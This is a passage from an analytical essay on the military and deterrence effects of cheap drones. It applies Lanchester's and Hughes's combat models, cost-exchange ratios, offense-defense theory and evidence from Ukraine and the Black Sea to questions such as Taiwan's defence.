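Drones of quality 9 lose in the first row and win in the other two. The square law is best treated as the most favourable case for numbers. Anyone who relies on it to argue for cheap drones needs some reason to think that most of the drones can fight at the same time.

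### Salvoes and saturation

Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, thought that Lanchester's equations suited guns and not missiles. Guns wear an enemy down with a steady stream of shells. A missile attack comes in a single pulse, or salvo, and the defender can shoot part of it down. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992), Hughes gives this equation for one salvo:

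defender's losses = (missiles fired − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship.

The number of well-aimed missiles fired equals the number of attacking ships times the number each ship fires. The number stopped equals the number of defending ships times the number each can shoot down. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present.

Large numbers matter most for drones, which can overwhelm air defences when more arrive than the defences can stop. This is called *saturation*. Suppose a city's air defences can stop 80 drones in one raid. If the attacker sends 100, 20 get through. If it sends 200, 120 get through, so doubling the raid multiplies the hits by six. This gives an attacker a reason to save up its drones. Ten raids of 80 would cause no damage as long as the defenders could reload between them, while one raid of 800 would put 720 drones through.

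*A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) shows that a fleet with twice as many ships can match one whose ships each have twice the striking power, twice the defences and twice the ability to absorb hits.

Hughes also found that results become unstable when forces can deal out much more damage than they can survive. For example, suppose a force of eight launchers attacks a force of ten without warning, and each launcher on either side can send four drones, shoot down two, and survive no hits. The smaller force sends 32 drones, the larger one shoots down 20, and the remaining 12 are enough to disable all ten launchers. If the larger force had fired first, it would have disabled all eight of its opponent's launchers, so in this example firing first matters more than having more launchers.

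### Where drone warfare departs from the models

Neither Hughes's nor Lanchester's equations were built for attack drones, and they fit different parts of a drone war. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), an article published by the US Army War College, treats drones as salvo weapons. Troops who gather on the way to the front attract more drones, so Hughes's equations favour spreading out. Troops still have to gather to take a position, and Lanchester's equations apply for that short period, once the enemy's drones are out of action. Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, wanted armies to concentrate at the decisive point, but according to the Hoover Institution, cheap accurate weapons let a commander apply mass across a much wider area.

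Using Lanchester's equations to calculate survivors makes little sense for drones that blow themselves up. These drones are more like shells than soldiers, and they usually attack vehicles and people rather than other drones. The 265 survivors in the example are possible only in a fight between reusable machines. On the Ukrainian front, it is the pilots and their crews who survive to fight again, so the equations would have to be applied to them instead of the drones.

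Range can matter more than numbers or quality. Davis calculates that one pilot, flying one drone at a time, could attack an American M1A2 tank six times before the tank came close enough to fire back. The price of one Javelin anti-tank missile also buys more than 130 small attack drones, enough for 13 hits even if only one drone in ten succeeds. This comparison leaves out the pilot's time and the chance that a jammer defeats most of the drones.

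Jamming also violates the assumption that weapons fail independently. If 400 drones use the same radio link, an enemy that learns to jam it may disable nearly all of them at once. A shared software fault could have the same effect. A force of 200 drones with varied radio links and software could therefore be worth more than 400 identical ones, which neither equation would predict.

Newer models simulate how swarms move as well as how they shoot. In the scenario studied in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), if the range of the defenders' weapons is below a certain minimum, the attackers fight as if they had 10 to 100 times as many drones. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) estimates how many defenders are needed to protect a valuable target from 50 attackers with longer-ranged weapons. A simplified version of its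 model wrongly suggested that far fewer than 50 were enough. In that version, defenders kept steering the swarm away after they had been destroyed, an error labelled "ghost herding" in the paper. In two corrected versions, the defence needed about 52 and 65 drones, or about 37 and 30 when the defenders had the better weapons.

Even careful models of the same fight disagree by about a quarter, and predicting a real battle is harder still. Hughes describes work by T. R. Beall, who found that simple equations could reproduce historical sea battles if they used details of what had happened, such as which ships fired, when they started and how often they hit. Without those details, no model could reproduce the battles, however complex it was. These equations can show why numbers might matter, but a government cannot use them to calculate how many drones will deter its neighbour.

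### The RAND study of four competitions

Burdette and colleagues (2026) at RAND apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For each, they examine how AI could change which approach works best. They call the result a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment.

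ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* uses Lanchester's square law to show how quantity can offset quality. In its example, 300 superb robotic fighters battle 950 simpler, cheaper ones, and each of the 300 is nine times as lethal. Under the law, a force's strength is the lethality of each unit times the square of the number of units. The better force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheaper one 950² = 902,500, so the cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left.

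The cheaper side's margin is small, though ScienceBlog writes that it wins "every time". If 50 of the 950 aircraft broke down before the battle, the two sides would be exactly equal. The researchers took the nine-to-one figure from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. They suggest this is probably about as large an edge as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

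Other evidence from air combat is mixed. Vernon notes in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that air battles tend to be lopsided and that the American F-15 has shot down 104 aircraft without a loss. But many of those victories came against air forces with worse training and equipment, so they are weak evidence about a war between equals. In mock battles over Nevada in the 1970s, simple F-5 fighters carrying modern missiles defeated F-15s and F-14s. The US Air Force afterwards settled on a mix of F-15s and cheaper F-16s.

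The study's more important claim is that a side choosing quantity no longer needs a bigger total budget. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit or trained pilot, and its owner can keep it in storage for years like a missile. RAND estimates that China's J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At those prices, 950 robotic aircraft would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, so the larger force in the example would also be the cheaper one.

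The researchers expect AI to make war more confusing, even though it will process sensor data faster. An army could use AI to run decoys, fake radio traffic and time its movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The researchers call such systems "fog of war machines". They argue partly that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a commander rarely needs a perfect solution. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

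They expect less change in command. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, and faster thinking at either level will not remove that difference. Armies will therefore probably keep *mission command*, in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them. In cyberspace, they expect defenders to gain if AI helps programmers write software with fewer flaws. But AI systems can themselves be attacked, and an enemy who took over a network's AI security monitor could reach everything it protects.

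Burdette and colleagues conclude that the US military should use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Mass and deception matter most for weaker states, because drones and decoys are cheap. But the study does not limit these methods to weaker states, and its advice is for the United States, which has the largest military budget in the world.

### The cost of stopping a drone

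Hughes's equation includes the number of drones but not the cost of stopping them. The *cost-exchange ratio* is what the defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the weapon cost the attacker. A ratio above 1 means the defender is spending more than the attacker.

The US Army puts the price of a Shahed drone at $30,000 to $50,000, according to Army Times' *US Army turns to Ukraine-tested drones to counter Iranian UAV threat* (2026). A missile for the Patriot air defence system costs $3 million to $6 million, according to Robotics Press' *Merops Interceptor Drone*. The Merops, a small interceptor drone first used in Ukraine, costs about $15,000, roughly a tenth of the price of Raytheon's Coyote interceptor, according to Particle.news' *Army Buys 13,000 Low-Cost Merops Interceptors To Counter Iranian Shaheds*. Army officials expect the price of a Merops to fall below $10,000 with mass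 production, and TWZ's *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven in Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds* mentions $3,000 to $5,000 for larger orders.

| Interceptor | Price | Cost-exchange ratio against a Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3–6 million | 60 to 200 |
| Coyote | about $150,000 | 3 to 5 |
| Merops, current price | about $15,000 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Merops, lowest forecast price | $3,000–5,000 | 0.06 to 0.17 |

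In April 2026 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Congress that the army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptors within about eight days of the start of the Iran war. He said this put the United States "on the right end of the cost curve" (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones*, 2026). At $15,000 each, the order cost about $195 million, the price of 33 to 65 Patriot missiles.

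The table assumes that every interceptor hits. If Merops needs two attempts on average, its ratio doubles to between 0.6 and 1, and at four attempts the defender spends more than the attacker. Nobody outside the army can check how many attempts it needs, because officials have not released the number of engagements. The prices also leave out radars, launchers and crews, which an army must pay for even when there are no attacks.

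A defender who looked only at this ratio would make bad decisions, because it leaves out the damage the drone would do. A $4 million Patriot missile costs about 100 times as much as a Shahed, but if the Shahed is heading for a parked F-35 fighter worth about $80 million, the missile is worth firing as long as it improves the aircraft's chance of survival by more than 5 percentage points. If the drone is going to land in a field, firing even a Merops would waste money.

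The defender's budget matters as well. Suppose an attacker spends $1 billion on Shaheds, enough for 20,000 to 33,000 of them. Stopping them all with Coyotes would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, which is well under one per cent of a year's American defence spending but might be more than a small country could pay. A rich defender often runs out of interceptors before it runs out of money. Stopping the same attack with Patriots would cost at least $60 billion, and the factories would need many years to make the missiles.

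The ratio can also change quickly. A few years ago, drones looked like a way to bankrupt any defender that relied on expensive missiles, and Horowitz and Schwartz called that exchange a losing proposition over time. Merops has since given defenders the cost advantage against slow, propeller-driven Shaheds. It flies at just over 280 kilometres an hour, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Deploys Merops Interceptor Drones to Counter Iranian Shahed-136 Swarm Threat*, so it may not catch the jet-powered versions that Russia now launches. It also cannot stop ballistic missiles. An attacker can also send decoys, and if a Merops destroys a $3,000 decoy, the ratio goes back up to 5.

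### Who gains from cheap numbers

Cheap weapons help a weaker state most when its rival has spent its money on a small number of expensive ones. In an example using RAND's figures, a great power has 300 advanced fighters, each nine times as lethal as a robotic aircraft and 4.7 times as expensive. Its neighbour can afford only 200 such fighters, and would lose badly with them. For the same money, it could buy 940 robotic aircraft. If strength is lethality (1 for a robotic aircraft) times the square of the number of aircraft, the neighbour then has a strength of 883,600 against 810,000, and wins.

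A neighbour with only a third of the great power's budget could buy 470 robotic aircraft, for a strength of about 221,000, but would still lose. At these prices, a state needs nearly two-thirds of its rival's budget to match its strength. Very small states would need much cheaper weapons, or a way of fighting that did not require them to destroy the enemy's whole force.

The great power could copy its neighbour and buy 1,410 robotic aircraft for the price of its 300 fighters. These would destroy the neighbour's 940 and leave about 1,050 in the air. The square law that helped the smaller state now works against it, because a budget one and a half times as large gives more than twice the fighting strength. A side with three times as many robotic aircraft of equal quality would have nine times the strength and would lose about 6 per cent of its force to win.

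This is why manufacturing capacity matters so much to the argument. Davis asks what would happen if China, which has far more industry than Ukraine, began to mass-produce drones for war. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, expect cheap drones to help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. This is plausible if those forces consist mostly of ships, aircraft and tanks, but less so if the other side can also build more drones, as China's commercial drone industry suggests it could.

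But a great power can rarely commit its whole force to one war. If it had to keep half of its 1,410 aircraft on another border, the smaller neighbour's 940 would face only 705, and the neighbour would win the first battle with about 620 left. The neighbour's safety would depend on whether the great power could bring up the other half, or build replacements, before the neighbour could replace its own losses.

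## Whether AI weapons favour attackers or defenders

In Lanchester's and Hughes's equations, both sides have the same task of destroying the other's forces. In an invasion, the attacker has to cross open ground and keep what it takes, while the defender can hide and wait. If AI weapons mostly help the defender, a small state may be safe with fewer drones than its neighbour, but if they mostly help the attacker, it may be in danger even with more.

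### Jervis's four cases

The security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the same weapons serve both. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the US political scientist Robert Jervis described four cases, based on whether each of these conditions holds.

In his account, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Cost is one way to measure this. Suppose two neighbours each spend $10 billion on forces that could invade. If it takes 50 cents of defence to stop a dollar of attack, each can be safe by spending $5 billion on defence. If it takes two dollars, each needs $20 billion, and striking first starts to look like the cheaper option.

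| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous case. A state that wants only safety has to arm like an aggressor. | States still alarm one another, but each can afford enough defence. |
| Weapons can be told apart | Peaceful states can recognise one another, and a neighbour that buys attack weapons gives warning. An aggressor may still win. | The safest case. A state can protect itself without threatening anyone. |

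Different drones belong in different cases. Short-range attack drones belong at the top right, because they have so far helped defenders on land, but a crew can use the same drone to stop an assault or to support one. Interceptor drones such as the Merops come closest to the bottom right, because they are built to hit other drones. But they could also cover an advancing army, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did when its troops crossed the Suez Canal in 1973.

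Long-range drones are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis's definition of attack includes taking territory, and these drones can destroy a refinery but cannot occupy it. Outsiders can recognise them by their size and fuel load, but cannot tell whether the owner plans to strike first or only to strike back. Software makes the owner's intentions even harder to judge, because an update could let a thousand drones attack together.

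Leaders can also misjudge which side has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that most analysts before the First World War failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had given defenders a large advantage.

### Why growing numbers can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, distinguish new kinds of weapon from larger numbers of an existing kind. The effects of new kinds are hard to predict because armies need new tactics for them, which they find partly by trial and error. The effects of larger numbers are more regular. When both sides' forces grow, they argue, the growth often helps the attacker while numbers are low and the defender once they are high, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

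This is because a small defending force leaves gaps, and more attackers can exploit more of them until the defender has enough forces to close them all. In a simple example, each defending drone crew watches one kilometre of a 100-kilometre border and stops everyone who tries to cross there. The attacker has as many assault teams as the defender has crews, and each team picks a kilometre at random.

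| Crews and teams on each side | Border left open | Teams that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 per cent | 9 |
| 50 | 50 per cent | 25 |
| 90 | 10 per cent | 9 |
| 100 | None | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, yet raising both from 10 to 50 nearly triples the number of successful crossings, and raising both from 50 to 100 reduces it to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in software. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 50 of them at random, the attacker will know about 25 that the defender has not fixed. If each side finds 90, the attacker will know about 9.

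The result changes if the attacker has reconnaissance drones good enough to find the gaps. All 50 teams would then get through at 50, and all 90 at 90, so the advantage would pass to the defender only when the last gaps closed. The result also changes if attackers can overwhelm a crew. If each crew can stop only one team and all 100 teams rush the same kilometre, 99 get through. Even if every crew could reach ten kilometres in both directions, only 21 could fire at that spot, and 79 teams would still cross. Defenders therefore need to catch attackers while they are gathering, or to have crews that can each stop many teams.

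Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to drone swarms. As swarms grow, they could at first help attackers, who can pick out weakly defended targets, but defensive swarms could win if numbers grow far enough. They do not estimate where the turning point lies, and they acknowledge that the idea may be mistaken. The turning point can also differ between targets. A front line is a continuous strip that crews can fill, whereas a country's power stations, bridges and refineries are scattered across its territory.

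### The front in Ukraine

Drones now cause most military casualties in Ukraine. Ukrainian figures attribute 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties in September 2026 to drones, or about 70 per cent (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). The defence ministry says it has video of every drone hit it counts. But Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to film and claim drone strikes, while a shell fired from far away leaves no such record. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower.

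The depth of the area that drones threaten is better evidence of which side they favour than the share of deaths they cause. Rushton reports that the "kill zone", in which drones find and hit whatever moves, reaches 20 kilometres. A soldier on foot needs about five hours to cross that distance. A tank could cross it in under an hour but is far easier to see. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in September that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults.

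Russian troops infiltrate instead, a few at a time and mostly on foot. Some use donkeys and horses to carry supplies, according to CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*. It concludes that defenders who can dig in and counter drones will have a significant advantage over anyone crossing open land. The retired Ukrainian colonel Konstantin Mashovets thinks infiltration is becoming less effective too, because Ukrainian units have become better at finding infiltrators and Russia has fewer men to send.

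Very little ground changes hands. For November 2026, the counts do not even agree on who gained:

- The Institute for the Study of War found a net Russian gain of less than 20 square kilometres, as reported in Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026).
- Viktor Kostenko (2026), of the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, gives a net Ukrainian gain of 88 square kilometres and calls November the fourth month of the year in which Russia lost ground overall.
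- A retired officer of the Russian-backed militia in Luhansk claimed that Russia had taken about 300, according to the Russian outlet Lenta.ru.

Infiltration probably explains part of the disagreement. The institute estimated that Russian troops had entered 232 square kilometres, including places they did not control, and that Ukraine had freed or cleared 214. Leaving out the uncontrolled places would make the result look worse for Russia. Even the Russian claim amounts to only about 0.05% of Ukraine's area. The Ukrainian general staff estimates that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month, which would be more than 3,400 for each square kilometre of Russia's net gain as measured by the institute.

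In October, Russia took about 137 square kilometres but lost more than that, its second month in a row of net losses, according to the institute's assessment cited in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026).

All this fits the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which both sides have enough drones to leave few gaps. It does not prove that drones are the cause, because minefields, trenches and a shortage of soldiers, all present in this war, also slow attacks. Attacks can still succeed, since Ukraine has been retaking ground despite the drones. Cole reports that a Ukrainian operation near Lyman stopped Russia from surrounding a belt of fortified cities in Donetsk.

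### The Black Sea

Ukraine has almost no navy, but it has used robot boats to cripple Russia's Black Sea Fleet. One model, the Magura V5, carries 500 to 700 pounds of explosives and is small enough to slip past radar into a harbour, according to CSIS. In May 2025, boats of a later model fired missiles that shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters, the first time a sea drone had destroyed fighter aircraft.

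Ukrainian missiles, as well as the boats, helped push back Russia's fleet. Missiles sank its flagship, the *Moskva*, in 2022. By the end of 2023 Russia had moved many of its larger ships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to Novorossiysk on its own coast, and Ukraine had reopened a shipping lane for its exports.

Ukraine attacked in each raid, but in the war as a whole it was defending its coast and trade. The boats could keep Russian warships away without giving Ukraine the means to land an army in Crimea. In Jervis's terms they helped the defence, because they made it harder to use the sea for conquest. But an aggressor could use the same boats against a neighbour's merchant ships, and a country that depends on seaborne trade might find them more threatening than reassuring.

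### Destroying things at long range

Attackers are doing much better behind the front. Russia sent some 1,960 drones against Ukrainian cities in a single week, according to Zelenskyy. Its army gained next to nothing on the ground in November, but on 1 December 2026 Russia attacked the bridges over the Dnipro with drones, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. For several hours, no transport linked the two halves of Kyiv. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) describes three daytime strikes in a row as part of an intensifying campaign.

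Ukraine does the same to Russia. It has reportedly hit targets 2,500 kilometres from the border, and its strikes on refineries have reduced Russian fuel output. Hill (2026), writing in *Ukraine Update*, a newsletter sympathetic to Ukraine, says that production recovered when the strikes paused for two weeks in October and fell again when they resumed. If that is right, the attacker has to keep striking, because repair crews undo much of the damage.

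Air defence resembles the early rows of the border example, because a raid can go wherever the defences are thin and the defender has to guard everything worth hitting. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* recommends more warning sensors, cheap interceptors and weapons such as lasers, which would close gaps in the defences. If interceptors become plentiful enough, defenders of cities might gain the advantage too, at least against slow drones, though not against ballistic missiles.

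Hammes and Montgomery (2024) wrote that sensors and mass-produced precision weapons were creating a period of "defensive dominance" on land, at sea and in the air. The war in Ukraine supports this claim on land and largely at sea. It supports the claim about the air only in a narrow sense, because flying piloted aircraft over enemy territory is now dangerous but drones and missiles still get through every week. A state may therefore be able to hold its border and still lose its electricity to long-range strikes. It would then fear its neighbours' drones even if no neighbour could conquer it.

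### Whether attackers can break through again

Some analysts expect drones to help attackers, even though drones have so far made attacking harder. In *The Art of Swarming*, a CSIS report, Jensen (2026) accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place. But he argues that drone swarms can make offensives viable again if commanders have a clear plan for using them, and he explores how US forces could use swarms this way in Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics.

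A true swarm could plausibly help an attacker because it separates firepower from soldiers. Drones launched from many scattered places could arrive together at one short stretch of the front and overwhelm the crews there, and the troops would not have to gather until the way was open. The attacker in the border example could then rush a single kilometre without the dangerous hours of assembly. *Achtung Swarm* proposes special swarm units for this purpose and compares the problem to the one advocates of tanks and aircraft faced between the world wars.

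Jensen's three cases are hypothetical campaigns, and he is not a neutral judge. In *Operational Art for the Replicator Initiative* (2023) he called himself a "shameless swarming enthusiast". Fink and Westlake write in *NATO Drones* (2026) that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, although a Ukrainian maker of guidance software said in January that the state of swarming was overstated. Any swarms in use have not yet broken the front, but this is weak evidence against Jensen, because his argument concerns swarms used with a plan and probably in much larger numbers.

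If he is right, the line of drone crews that now protects small states would work only until a richer neighbour could field good swarms. Since swarming depends on software and reorganisation, the first army to master it might keep its advantage for some years.

Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, thinks part of this hope repeats an old mistake. US military leaders plan to clear a path for tanks with massed drone strikes, much as First World War generals tried to clear one for infantry with ever larger artillery bombardments. Dougherty says the bombardments made the generals' situation worse. Movement returned with a new vehicle, the tank. He expects today's equivalent to be an uncrewed vehicle that flies just above the ground, so it can move fast and outflank an enemy as armoured units once did. Most drones today only deliver explosives, but this vehicle would be part of the manoeuvring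 force.

The comparison explains why attacks fail better than it predicts what would make them succeed. A tank could carry armour and support the infantry who held the ground behind it, whereas a low-flying machine has to stay light, so small drones could bring it down. Soldiers or ground robots would also still have to hold the ground it reached. Dougherty places the change over the next decade and beyond.

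### The sceptics

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and two colleagues, studies the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It rejects the claims that drones favour the offence, make weak and strong states more equal, and do away with close combat. It argues that air warfare remains a contest between hiding and finding, and that a competent air defence can easily shoot down drones that cannot hide. Armies do well with drones when they also have electronic warfare, trained crews and other weapons to support them.

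Their cases involved mainly larger drones, which cost millions of dollars and fly high enough for radar to detect. The argument from vulnerability applies less to small, expendable drones. Two of the conclusions have still held up well in Ukraine: drones have not given attackers an advantage in taking ground, and soldiers still have to clear trenches and buildings at close quarters. It is less clear whether drones make weak and strong sides more equal, because Russia also has millions of them.

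Biddle's explanation starts from how armies fight. He argues that troops can survive very lethal weapons if they use cover, spread out, suppress the enemy's fire and combine infantry, armour and artillery, and that they will be slaughtered if they don't. The early war in Ukraine gives him some support. In September 2022 Ukraine took back thousands of square kilometres within weeks around Kharkiv, where Russia held its line thinly, while attacks on deep, prepared defences stalled. Drones were present in both cases, though far fewer than now.

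*The Illusion of the Drone Dome* (Rivero, 2026) advises US Army commanders to combine jamming, decoys, artillery and their own drones to blind the enemy at one place for a limited time, and to advance during that time rather than wait for a perfect shield against drones. Armoured vehicles averaging 20 kilometres an hour would take about an hour to cross a kill zone 20 kilometres deep, so the enemy would have to stay blinded for that long, and longer for supplies to follow.

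Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, can also imagine a complete modern force pushing through drones before they have much effect. He adds that military novelties rarely keep their advantage for long, since opponents adapt to them. This is a reason to doubt both that attackers will stay stuck and that any new way of attacking will work for long.

Some evidence suggests that better armies would also be vulnerable to drones. Dougherty cites exercises in the past year in which Ukrainian drone units quickly defeated front-line NATO armour. Exercises are weaker evidence than combat, because the outcome depends on how much artillery, jamming and air power the organisers let each side use. But sceptics can less easily blame these defeats on bad tactics, as they could with poorly trained Russian units.

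Older assessments also need to be read with caution. In a 2024 study for CNAS, a US think tank, Stacie Pettyjohn found that drones in Ukraine worked in "stacks" of different types rather than in swarms. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) summarises her conclusion that drones were an evolution in warfare and not yet a revolution. That was a fair reading in early 2024, but Ukraine's drone output has since more than tripled, and the tank has nearly vanished from assaults. How armies fight has changed more than the sceptics expected. Their claim that drones alone do not decide who wins is better supported.

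### What each side should expect to see

These views imply different forecasts, which future fighting could test.

| View | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance (Hammes and Montgomery) | Well-equipped attackers stall too, in other wars as well as this one | A quick advance through a front full of drones |
| Offensive-then-defensive scaling (Garfinkel and Dafoe) | Raids on cities do less damage once interceptors are plentiful | Damage keeps rising however many interceptors both sides build |
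| Swarms restore the offence (Jensen) | Large, coordinated swarms open gaps that troops then use | Armies field such swarms in quantity and the front stays still |
| New vehicles are needed (Dougherty) | Massed drone strikes destroy a great deal but do not get tanks through | Tanks advance far behind massed drone strikes |
| Skill matters most (Biddle, Rivero) | Armies that combine their weapons well break through, especially where defences are thin | Skilled, fully equipped armies stall even against thin defences |

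Jensen and Dougherty could both be partly right, since a swarm might open a gap that tanks are too slow or too visible to use. The forecast about cities will probably be tested first, because Russia and Ukraine are both increasing their raids and their interceptors.

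## What drones can deter, by denial and by punishment

Drones have made it very hard to take ground in Ukraine, and long-range raids still reach power stations and refineries. A government thinking of attacking a state armed with drones would therefore have reason to fear that its invasion might stall and that its own territory might come under attack. Drones deter the attack only if the government fears these outcomes before the war starts. If deterrence fails, drones that perform well can still save the defender from defeat.

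### What deterrence demands

A threat deters only if the defender is able and willing to carry it out and the adversary knows this. Asadian stresses the adversary's knowledge in *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*.

Cheap drones do well at denial, at least on land and near a coast, but are weaker at punishment because each one carries little explosive. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, the American LUCAS drone costs $35,000 and carries a 40-pound warhead about 500 miles. A JASSM, a stealthy cruise missile, costs $2.6 million and carries a 1,000-pound warhead. Twenty-five LUCAS drones carry the same total weight for $875,000. Even if every JASSM reached its target, the drones would cost less per pound delivered as long as more than about a third of them got through. But 25 small explosions may not destroy a bridge or bunker that one large explosion would.

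Deterrence by denial requires little proof of will, since an invaded country will obviously use whatever weapons it has. Deterrence by punishment requires more, because a weak state that strikes a strong one must expect to be hit back. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, and Asadian notes that advance warning helped prevent American deaths. This restraint avoided a larger war, but it also made Iranian retaliation look bearable.

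Knowledge is probably the hardest demand for drones to meet, because an attacker cannot inspect their software. A state can show what its weapons do by using them, but that also reveals how they work. *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that American and Israeli planners learned more from Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024 than they could have from satellites. Israel intercepted almost all the missiles, so Iran's threat looked weaker after each attack.

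### Drones and nuclear weapons

As a means of punishment, drones fall well short of nuclear weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cheap drones |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of harm | Any weapon that arrives will do terrible damage | Depends on numbers, jamming and repairs, so an attacker can talk itself into optimism |
| Scale of harm | One can destroy the centre of a city | One can wreck a radar or set a tanker on fire |
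| Speed of effect | Minutes, if a missile carries the weapon | Hours to reach a distant target, and weeks of raids to hurt a country |
| Chance of interception | Even a small chance of failure is frightening | Defenders often stop most of them, and may accept the rest |

A government can live with a few conventional warheads getting through its defences, but hardly with a high chance of losing a city to a nuclear one. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. FPRI (2025), a US research institute, reports only about nine impacts, all from ballistic missiles, which is 7.5 per cent of the ballistic missiles fired. If ten nuclear-armed missiles had faced the same defences, each with the same independent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one arriving would have been 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or about 54 per cent. With 30 missiles it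 would have been about 90 per cent.

Drones have an advantage over nuclear weapons in that a government can believably threaten to use them in response to a minor attack, because it can send ten of them at a single fuel depot and then stop. Hardly anyone would believe a nuclear threat over the same attack. Drones may therefore deter small provocations better than large wars.

Drones are also hard to destroy in advance, since their owner can hide thousands of them in sheds and lorries. A drone force can therefore provide something like a second-strike capability, though with far less destructive power.

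Threatened governments are unlikely to see drones as a replacement for nuclear weapons. *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence* predicts that Iran's leaders will conclude that staying just short of a nuclear weapon is more dangerous than building one, and that other governments will draw the same lesson.

### The porcupine argument

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the US weapons company Anduril Industries, wants the United States to turn its allies into "prickly porcupines", countries that a stronger enemy could defeat but would usually rather leave alone. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he defended his earlier remark that the United States should stop being the "world police" and become the "world gun store". He argued that Americans will not support another large ground war for someone else, even in a just cause, so the country should equip others willing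 to fight for themselves. It would have to deliver on time and keep weapons in stock, because buyers can also go to China or Russia.

Luckey would profit from this policy. The interviewer put Anduril's expected revenue for 2026 at about $4.3 billion, up from $1 billion in 2024, and its value at around $60 billion. Luckey said the company's most mature products earn a profit margin of about 40 per cent. His financial interest is a reason to look for support from people who do not sell drones, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

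Luckey discusses Taiwan more than any other ally. In *I Saw the Future of War* (2025), a speech to students at National Taiwan University, he urged them to build such weapons in large numbers. He cited Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian airfields and the retreat of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Both came after Russia had invaded, so they show that drones helped Ukraine resist, but not whether more drones would have prevented the war.

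The US military has a similar plan, which is a form of deterrence by denial. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who had just taken command of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed systems and make it a "hellscape" for an invading fleet. The aim was to hold China off for about a month while other forces arrived.

Geography favours the plan because an army invading Taiwan has to cross about 80 miles of open sea at the narrowest point, in ships that are large, slow and easy to see, whereas Russian soldiers can infiltrate on foot in small groups. But the distance also rules out some of the cheapest weapons for most of the crossing. CSIS gives small first-person-view drones a range of roughly 20 miles, so Taiwan could use them against landing craft and troops on the beaches, but not against ships loading in Chinese ports. Attacking those ships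 would take longer-ranged drones such as LUCAS, or robot boats.

Independent analysts support part of Luckey's case. In *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a US think tank, argue that the Pentagon should buy cheap weapons in quantity. CSIS also sees a role for such weapons, but expects a war with China to require large numbers of expensive missiles as well, because China has strong air defences and thousands of missiles of its own. Delivery is also a problem, since the Pentagon's Replicator programme, started largely with China in mind, had supplied only hundreds of drones by its deadline.

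A blockade would be harder for drones to defeat than an invasion. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and, unlike Ukraine, has no land border across which allies could send supplies. China could use cheap drones and mines to frighten merchant ships away without landing any soldiers. Iran has been doing much the same in the Strait of Hormuz.

### The Iran war

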